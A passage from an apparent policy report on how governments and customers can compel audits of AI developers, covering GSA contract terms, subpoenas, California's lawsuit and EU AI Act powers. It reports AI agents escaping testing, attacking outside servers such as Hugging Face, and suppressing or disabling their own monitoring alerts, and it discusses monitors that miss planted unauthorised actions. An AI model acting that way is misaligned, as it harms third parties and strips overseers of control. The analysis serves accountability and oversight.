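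The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for US federal agencies. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that the GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its purchasing schedule in August 2025, so its contract terms can apply to frontier developers. On 28 September 2026 it issued a clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind those products. The clause took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, and officials may also add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

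Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains when the clause applies, Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of its deadlines, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes its testing and suspension powers. Together they give this picture:

| Part of the clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |
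| Scope | Automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors that the government chooses |
| Records | A summary of the steps that the system recorded, but no explanation of the model's internal reasoning |
| Who may inspect | The government |
| Notice from the contractor | 30 days before adding or replacing a model; seven days for a change that materially weakens safeguards or performance; 72 hours for an incident that may affect government data |
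| Confidentiality | The contractor keeps ownership of its models and earlier technology |
| Duty to fix | Daily reports on an incident until it is over |
| Remedy | The government may suspend use at any time. If it terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of the affected order |

The notice periods are valuable because a tester who knows 30 days ahead that a contractor will replace a model can plan a new test, and a report of weakened safeguards provides a dated statement to check against the logs. The power to choose "other factors" is also broad. But automated assessments test the model from outside, and these provisions don't let officials read training code or interview engineers.

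A June draft of the clause was more explicit about confidentiality and repair. It did not require contractors to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractor would also have received written notice of the failure, the information needed to understand it and a chance to fix it before owing decommissioning costs. The draft allowed the government to suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", whereas the final wording on suspension doesn't mention repair. An agency can therefore stop using a faulty model more freely, but this doesn't require the developer to fix the model for other users.

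The remedy is also modest. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million towards the cost of removing its system. A large developer would probably worry more about losing future government business.

### Where ordinary wording stops

The GSA clause would not help an auditor check the claim about the invented developer's 1 million agent runs. These were internal runs, so no agency bought them, and they probably contained no government data. If one of the agents broke into another company's server, the developer would probably not have to report it, even if it sold the same model to many federal agencies. The duty to report within 72 hours covers incidents that affect a model used for the contract and may affect government data.

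The clause also excludes metadata and logs from the "data outputs" that the government owns. An agency may have a record of the steps its own system took but no claim to the network logs that would show where an agent connected.

Similar gaps exist between suppliers. If a contractor builds a product on another company's model, its duties pass to that company only if it handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship." The principle is sensible for protecting data, but authorship matters when checking a model's safety, because the company that trained the model holds the evidence about its training. Legal 500 warns that a contractor may depend on this company to learn about incidents and changes. The contractor must vet its subcontractors but may use existing audit and certification documents to do so.

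Older audit clauses leave out even more. A typical one might allow the customer to "inspect records relating to the services once a year, on 30 days' notice". This wording excludes research models and training, which are not part of "the services", and new tests, which are not "records". A model could change several times between annual visits, and routine deletion could remove a month of logs during the notice period.

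A clause written for AI would name "every model, released or not, that shares training data, weights or safeguards with the product". It would allow tests as well as inspection, require the supplier to keep logs from the day it receives notice, and permit an extra visit after a serious incident or a change of model. It should also suspend deletion at the end of the contract. The GSA clause requires contractors to delete government data, specially trained weights and backups when a contract ends, unless an official directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but it could destroy the evidence an auditor needs if a fault is discovered a month later.

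### When the supplier says no

The history of the GSA clause shows that even the US government has to bargain. The first draft, in March 2026, would have let the government benchmark a system at any time without revealing its methods and then suspend or terminate the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of contractors, replied in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that burdensome terms can drive companies out of the government market.

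GSA narrowed the draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Much of the argument was about political bias, foreign components and ownership of data, so it is only partly evidence of resistance to audits. The final clause again narrowed the trigger and subcontractors' duties, but the government kept its right to test.

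A supplier can also refuse a term. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A developer prepared to lose the sale could reject an audit clause too. A hospital has much less to offer a supplier than the federal government does. If only a few suppliers have a model good enough for its purpose and all of them reject audits, the hospital has to accept their terms or do without a model.

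Even a customer with an access clause may find it difficult to enforce. To win damages, it would generally have to prove a loss, and a hospital that discovers a hidden test result may not have lost anything yet. Ending the contract would protect the hospital but not the developer's other customers. People outside the contract usually can't enforce it. The owner of a server that an agent attacked could not invoke GSA's rights against the developer, and neither could a journalist or a private auditor whom no party had appointed.

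### Contracts that keep auditors out

People who test a public model without the developer's cooperation have usually accepted a contract too. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade users to bypass its safety mitigations or reverse engineer its models. Such rules are reasonable for ordinary customers, since the company does not want people extracting instructions for a weapon. But they also forbid researchers from trying to get past the safeguards, which they have to do to find out whether the safeguards work.

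A researcher who breaks such terms may lose the account needed for the research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A talk on a related proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, describes researchers who fear losing both their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies. Developers give some people explicit permission through research access programmes, but the developers choose who gets in.

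Non-disclosure agreements often make an audit possible, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site, under a strict agreement. These agreements cause a problem when they define "confidential information" as everything an auditor learns during the visit. If a customer's auditor found that a monitor missed half of the unauthorised actions planted to test it, such an agreement could prevent the auditor from telling anyone but the customer, and other buyers would continue to rely on the same monitor. A narrower agreement would protect code, data and methods, but leave the auditor free to publish conclusions and report dangers to the authorities.

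### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. In a contractual safe harbour, a company declares that such research is authorised and that it won't take legal action over it, as HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* explains. HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their software. For AI, the promise should also cover the researcher's account, because a developer could otherwise end the research by closing the account without suing.

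A legal safe harbour from the government could offer protection that a company's promise can't, because a developer can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear how far that policy helps with AI safety research, because a person who gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice hasn't necessarily found a security flaw. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours for auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

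In 2024 OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security researchers to academic research on model safety, and Cohere permitted adversarial tests of its interface if researchers disclosed flaws responsibly. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt instead of writing its own. According to CyberScoop, it covers safety flaws and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security.

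A researcher should read the developer's disclosure policy before starting, because some policies don't mention AI and others exclude reports about what a model says. Even a generous safe harbour only makes it safer to test what the researcher can already access.

### Whether contracts can spread a standard

Supporters of audits by contract argue, reasonably, that widespread demand could ease some of these limits. If enough buyers and insurers ask for the same certificate, a developer may find it easier to get one than to argue with each of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into procurement, with stronger requirements for health and defence, and require suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer might then demand an audit even where the agency buying the system had not. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company,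 which would benefit from such requirements, but the mechanism is plausible.

Some evidence suggests it has begun to work for AI agents. LRQA names UiPath and Intercom, which sell business software, as early adopters of AIUC-1 alongside ElevenLabs. A second audit firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation to audit against the standard. Both firms earn money from the standard's spread, and neither its adoption nor the accreditation of auditors shows whether certified agents fail less often. None of the three adopters is a frontier developer. A certificate for an agent built on Claude or ChatGPT would reveal little about how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the underlying model.

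Procurement has gone less far. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* predicted that GSA's terms could spread to other agencies and to the general rules for federal purchasing. That may happen, but as of December 2026 the clause is two months old and has not yet gone through formal rulemaking. If it spreads in its present form, more agencies will be able to test the models they buy, but their contracts will still not cover the developers' internal models.

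## Subpoenas and other orders for documents and testimony

Unlike a customer's right to inspect what it buys, a government order for evidence can also cover a developer's internal models, and the developer can't avoid it by refusing a sale. US authorities had several such powers long before language models existed. They use them to investigate matters such as fraud, price-fixing and shortages of military supplies, and they can send the same orders to an AI company without an AI statute.

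Private auditors can benefit from these orders too. A state can hire an auditor to analyse what a developer hands over, and some of the evidence in a lawsuit usually becomes public.

### Who can order what

| Power | Who may use it | Trigger | What it reaches | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | Federal Trade Commission | Reason to believe the recipient may hold information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, or to antitrust violations | Documents, tangible things, written answers, testimony | The Commission asks a federal court to order compliance; defying the court is contempt |
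| Section 6(b) order | Federal Trade Commission | A decision to study a business or industry, with no suspected violation | Written reports and answers to specific questions | A court order, and a daily penalty if the default continues after notice |
| State investigative subpoena | A state's attorney general | A possible breach of state law, often on consumer protection | Documents, and usually answers and testimony | The state asks its own courts to enforce the subpoena |
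| Congressional subpoena | A committee of the House or Senate | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Documents and testimony | A contempt vote, then a prosecution or a civil suit |
| Court discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | A pending case | Relevant documents, data and testimony; inspection and testing of things | The judge can impose fines or treat disputed facts as proven |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president, who has delegated the power to the Commerce Department | A need for information to carry out the Act | Information, records and testimony; inspection of premises and property | A court order; a fine or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal |

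The civil investigative demand, which news reports usually call a subpoena, probably suits safety claims best. Once the Commission has passed a resolution authorising compulsory orders, a single commissioner can issue the demand, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under the U.S. Code (2011), the Commission needs only reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant material or information, so it need not show that the company lied. But the demand must describe each class of documents with "sufficient definiteness and certainty" for the company to identify them, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules.

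A developer exposes itself to this power mainly by making safety claims. If it tells customers that staff watch every agent when nobody does, it may have deceived them. A company that makes no such claims is harder to pursue, though the Commission can also act against "unfair" practices, broadly those that cause substantial harm people can't reasonably avoid.

A company that objects to a demand from the Federal Trade Commission must first petition the Commission itself. *The Federal Trade Commission's Enforcement Authority and Consumer Protection Priorities* (Cole, Kraver and Nash, 2025) reprints an order in which the Commission denied such a petition from Leader Automotive Group. A company whose petition is denied can still refuse to comply, and the Commission must then go to court to enforce the demand.

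The Federal Trade Commission can use Section 6(b) orders to put the same questions to a whole industry. In January 2024 it sent them to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to ExecutiveGov. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Commission ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their products and limit children's use of them. The Commission could similarly order every frontier developer to report how much of its internal agents' activity it monitors. That would allow the comparison between companies that METR avoided in its four-company report, though the companies would still be reporting on themselves.

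States can also act together. In June 2026, 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, health data, its treatment of minors and its chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without suspecting an offence. They often take testimony in public, which makes their inquiries more useful to outside auditors than a confidential investigation. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But a committee needs enough votes to issue a subpoena and to hold someone in contempt, and the Justice Department can decline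 to prosecute.

Court discovery can compel extensive disclosure, but only for parties to a lawsuit. When The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, a federal court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and the case reached trial in 2026, producing what Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) calls new evidence of possible governance failures. The coalition campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, so its reading is partisan, but it could cite the evidence because the trial was public. The two-year wait is a serious drawback for an auditor studying models that change every few months.

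The Defense Production Act has the broadest wording, because it lets the government inspect premises and property as well as records. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 of the Act to survey industries that supply the military. As of mid-2024, its last assessment of the AI industry was from 1994, according to the Institute for Law and AI. The Biden administration relied on this section when it required developers to report their safety tests. Opponents objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction, an argument the Institute considers legally dubious. Congress's 2019 renewal of the Act ran to September 2025, so an order issued in late 2026 would depend on a later extension.

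### The courts' test for an order

American courts give investigators considerable freedom. In the leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were obeying an earlier order against them. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said that an agency may check whether a company is obeying the law even out of "nothing more than official curiosity".

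An order passes the *Morton Salt* test if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. California's Supreme Court adopted much the same test for state investigations in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

Suppose an attorney general asks the invented developer for every alert from its 1 million agent runs between July and September, with the time and result of each review. If the developer had told customers that staff review every alert within 24 hours, a court would almost certainly enforce this request. It might not enforce a request for "everything about safety", because nobody could tell when the company had finished answering. The developer could also object to the cost of producing 1 million full transcripts, so a sensible investigator would ask for the complete register of runs and choose a sample from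 it.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued to OpenAI on 20 August, contains 16 requests, several of them very broad. Alabama asked for all materials relating to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack, all documents on any other break-in by an OpenAI agent, and the name of everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of any model test. OpenAI had until 14 September to reply.

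The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that several requests have no time limit and that none mentions Alabama's consumers. OpenAI could therefore have argued that parts of the subpoena exceeded the state's authority or were irrelevant to a consumer-protection inquiry. Judges often narrow such orders instead of cancelling them, so an investigator who asks for too much may mainly lose time.

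### Why the missing licence matters

A recipient can challenge a subpoena in court before complying, whereas a nuclear inspector can enter unannounced. The difference comes largely from the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to let a workplace-safety inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. But the Court made the warrant easy to get, since an inspector need not suspect a violation and can rely on a neutral plan for choosing which workplaces to visit. The inspector still needs a law that provides for inspections, and no federal statute creates an inspection programme for AI developers.

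The Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard that uncovered stolen vehicles. New York required people who dismantled cars to register, pay a fee and keep records for the police. The Court said warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business are reasonable if they serve a substantial government interest, they are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits them predictably enough to substitute for a warrant.

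In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels. The city had made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court struck this down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. It said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard.

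Hotels in Los Angeles needed licences too, so a licence alone does not make an industry closely regulated, but a detailed licensing scheme helps show that people entering the business should expect inspections. An AI developer in late 2026 can argue that it entered an ordinary, mostly unregulated business. State laws on frontier AI may weaken that argument over time, but for now a surprise search of the developer's offices without a warrant would probably be unconstitutional unless the developer consented or there was an emergency.

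The lack of a licence also strengthens the developer's claim to its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, challenged the government's power to disclose health and safety data the company had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. But when Monsanto submitted data after the law changed in 1978, it knew the disclosure rules and accepted them in return for registration. Its claim was stronger for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the law promised confidentiality.

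A developer that needs no licence has not agreed to disclosure in exchange for permission to sell, so a government that published the developer's training methods could not rely on such an agreement. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. The court doubted that the state could demand a company's secrets in exchange for merely allowing it to sell a lawful product.

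These cases restrict what an agency can publish more than what it can investigate. An agency can usually obtain a trade secret under a valid order if it keeps the secret confidential. An official may therefore learn exactly how a monitor failed but be unable to publish the details. METR's reviewers were similarly restricted by their agreements with developers.

### What a developer may withhold or decline to say

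Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice. *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) extended it to employees at all levels who talk to the company's lawyers for that purpose. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a monitor was off for a weekend, the developer can withhold the lawyer's notes but not the monitoring logs, and the engineer must answer truthfully if an investigator asks whether the monitor was off.

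A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, so after an incident a developer may ask its lawyers to commission the technical investigation. This doesn't always work. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

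Alabama told OpenAI to list every document it withheld, with its date, author, recipients and subject and the reason for withholding it. Such a list can help an investigator even if every document was validly withheld. For example, if the first document about an incident dates from two weeks before the company says it learned of the incident, the investigator can ask about the discrepancy.

A company can't refuse to produce documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals. An employee who fears prosecution can still decline to testify.

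The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company tell the public. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures. Courts are much less willing to let officials make a company publish its opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

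By that reasoning, a requirement to publish how often an agent left its test environment should be easier to defend than a requirement to declare that a model is dangerous. Neither case prevents an agency from demanding existing records for an investigation. But a court may stop an investigation that punishes speech. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, which had published reports critical of X. A developer that had publicly quarrelled with an administration could raise the same objection, though it would need evidence of retaliation.

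### California's subpoena and lawsuit

The states began with a letter to Sam Altman on 3 August 2026, in which 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, from records of earlier break-ins to staff concerns about safeguards. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it failed to do so. Such a letter takes almost no effort to send and makes it much riskier for a company to let routine deletion continue.

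On 30 September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI, which has its headquarters in the state. He announced it the next day. The California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

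Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued. In the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, he describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

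The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the underlying records, nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious or whether the count is complete.

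In the suit, California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about its safety, and of creating a public nuisance. California wants the court to order safer testing and the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count far more violations, for example one for each person OpenAI misled, but an order to change its testing would probably affect the company more.

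The lawsuit also gives California better tools for obtaining evidence. Under the state's rules of civil procedure, it can question witnesses under oath and demand to inspect, copy, test or sample OpenAI's electronic data and other property. OpenAI can object, and a judge will decide how far the state may go. A developer that ignores much of a subpoena, as California alleges OpenAI did, may therefore face more intrusive demands than the original ones. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

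### The federal demands and the evaluators' files

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The Commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told people with what it did.

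Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios report that the FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to third parties. METR would be an obvious recipient because its private report on the Hugging Face attack quotes much more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI let it publish. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse a witness from obeying a valid order, although it may require METR to notify the developer first.

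An evaluator's testimony would help the Commission check OpenAI's account against the evaluator's notes. It could also make developers more cautious about what they show evaluators, since investigators could obtain anything in an evaluator's files. An evaluator should explain this risk to a developer before the work starts, and neither should promise employees complete confidentiality. The Commission could reduce developers' caution by asking them for the original records first and questioning the evaluator only about what they withhold or dispute.

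### Whether subpoenas punish candour

Investigators use developers' own disclosures against them, which is a reasonable complaint for developers to have. Alabama's subpoena quotes OpenAI's blog post about the Hugging Face attack and turns its phrases into requests. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report the company published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A lawyer at another developer might well conclude that their company should publish less.

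The events of 2026 make disclosing first seem less risky than that lawyer might fear, however, because staying silent was also risky. According to the attorneys general, Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If publishing something were enough to keep investigators away, a company could protect itself with a partial account.

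Bonta's case also goes beyond what OpenAI disclosed. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it, and he complains that it still hasn't answered his questions. Investigators could reduce the risk to candour without giving up their cases by seeking lower penalties for a developer that reports an incident promptly and completely, and saving their harshest treatment for one that hides it.

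Alabama's demand for the names of employees who raised concerns is harder to defend. Those employees would be valuable witnesses, and the 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. But the demand requires the company to list its internal critics, which may discourage employees from raising concerns in the future. California's invitation to anyone with information to contact the state directly carries less of this risk, because employees decide for themselves whether to come forward.

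### What documents and testimony can prove

Internal documents are especially good evidence of a gap between what a company promised and what it did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its safety framework called for. To prove such a gap, an investigator needs the dated promise, records of what the company ran and, ideally, evidence of who knew about the difference.

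Suppose the invented developer published its claim about the 1 million runs on 5 October. The manager who signed the claim had replied to an internal message from 20 September reporting that the monitor missed half of the unauthorised actions testers had planted. The message would show that the manager had good reason to doubt the claim when signing it. That may be enough for a deception case, even though the message wouldn't show that any agent had attacked an outside system.

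Testimony can fill gaps in the written record. For example, an investigator can question an engineer under oath about a weekend when a monitor was off, whereas Apollo might need OpenAI to attest to what happened. The engineer may forget or lie, but lying would be a crime.

Documents are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave. Transcripts can show what an agent did on 11 July, and a test report can show how often it refused dangerous requests that month. Neither shows what the model would do with a new tool, a different instruction or a determined attacker, and if nobody at the company tried those conditions, there is no record of the results to obtain.

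An order could conceivably require the developer to hand over the model itself. Congress extended the Federal Trade Commission's demands to "tangible things" in 1994, according to a Commission notice from the period, and an agency could try to argue that this covers a drive holding the weights. The agency would then need secure machines powerful enough to run the model, staff who could test it, and the software that connected it to its tools. Without the developer's help, the agency might test a system quite different from the agent that ran in July.

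## Laws that compel model access or an audit without a licence

A subpoena for a model's weights may not be enough to test the model, but the European Union's AI Act can make the developer help. The Act lets a company train and release a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, without asking permission. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can still order the company to open the model for testing. Some American legislators would instead require developers to hire an outside auditor.

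The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. In May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies volunteering, much as the British and American institutes do.

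### From a letter to a fine

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market its provider. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties in four steps:

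| Step | When the Commission may take it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess whether the provider complies | Demand the documentation that the Act requires, and any other necessary information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Demand access to the model, including its source code |
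| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The provider is not complying, or an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Require compliance or safer practices; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Impose up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

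*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires an information request to state its purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission must need the information to assess compliance, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach. It could probably ask the invented developer for the register of its 1 million agent runs and the alerts they raised, if the agents used a model with systemic risk that the company also sells in Europe. The company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

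The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, one of which is that the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. Suppose the invented developer sends its written procedure for reviewing alerts but has never measured how many unauthorised actions its monitor misses. The AI Office can't get that number by writing to the developer again, so it would have a good reason to ask for access and run a test.

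The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, even if the developer has answered every request for documents. The Act mentions an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts as a typical prompt but doesn't require one. On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

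If the Commission then wants corrective measures, the provider may offer commitments, such as testing its monitor every month, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider has broken a commitment or supplied misleading information.

A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the same maximum applies to ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that denied the Commission's testers access to a model, even if the model later proved safe.

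Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It generally has five years from the conduct to decide on a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to ten years in total. For an offence committed in September 2026, the Commission would have until at least September 2031. The developer may not keep its logs that long, so an early request is useful even if the investigation takes years.

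### What access to the model may include

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. Access may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

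On paper, this is the employee-like access that Amodei proposed and that OpenAI's four assessors did not get. But the Commission can demand only the access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and a formal decision must list the tools, components, conditions and time limit. To check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the Commission might need only an interface with the safeguards switched on and off. It would have a stronger case for inspecting the weights and internal state if it suspected a hidden objective, because the model's replies can't rule one out.

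The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Sending 100,000 queries takes about 28 hours at one a second, but more than two months at one a minute. A developer could therefore obstruct an evaluation just by slowing the connection. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede the work.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of Commission officials' access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. If a developer could read the test questions, it could adjust the model to pass them. But the developer also loses its record of what the officials did, which it would want if a copy of the weights later appeared online. Some tests also need the logs. For example, an evaluator who plants an unauthorised action to see whether the monitor catches it has to leave the monitor running.

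A developer might also dispute whether its monitor is part of "the model". The regulation's references to hosting infrastructure and employee access support the Commission's position that it is, but no court has settled the question. Alerts, incident reports and board minutes are not part of the model on any reading, so officials would have to request them under Article 91.

Neither article mentions interviews with staff. The Commission has stronger powers over products built on a model than over the model itself. When the same company makes both, officials can inspect its premises and interview people about the product, according to Mondaq. They could probably use this power to ask who reviews alerts from a coding agent that the company sells. They would have a weaker legal basis for asking about a research agent that the company uses only internally.

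### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them from the scientific panel, through an open call or from a standing list. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the work.

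METR, Apollo and Accenture all have recent agreements with developers. The rule requires the Commission to weigh such agreements but does not automatically exclude anyone who has them. This seems sensible, because few people have tested a frontier model from the inside, and most of them did so under an agreement with its developer. The Commission would probably do better to appoint a mixed team than to insist on experts who have never worked with the industry.

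A provider may object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider clearly proves that the person fails the criteria. By contrast, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an outside assessor's team.

The public may learn little from an evaluation. Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission may disclose business secrets in its files only in limited circumstances, such as when it needs them to prove an infringement. If an evaluation finds nothing wrong, customers may never hear that it took place.

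### Keeping a model off the market

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, including preventing a provider from making a model available. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has preliminarily found that the provider infringed the Act.

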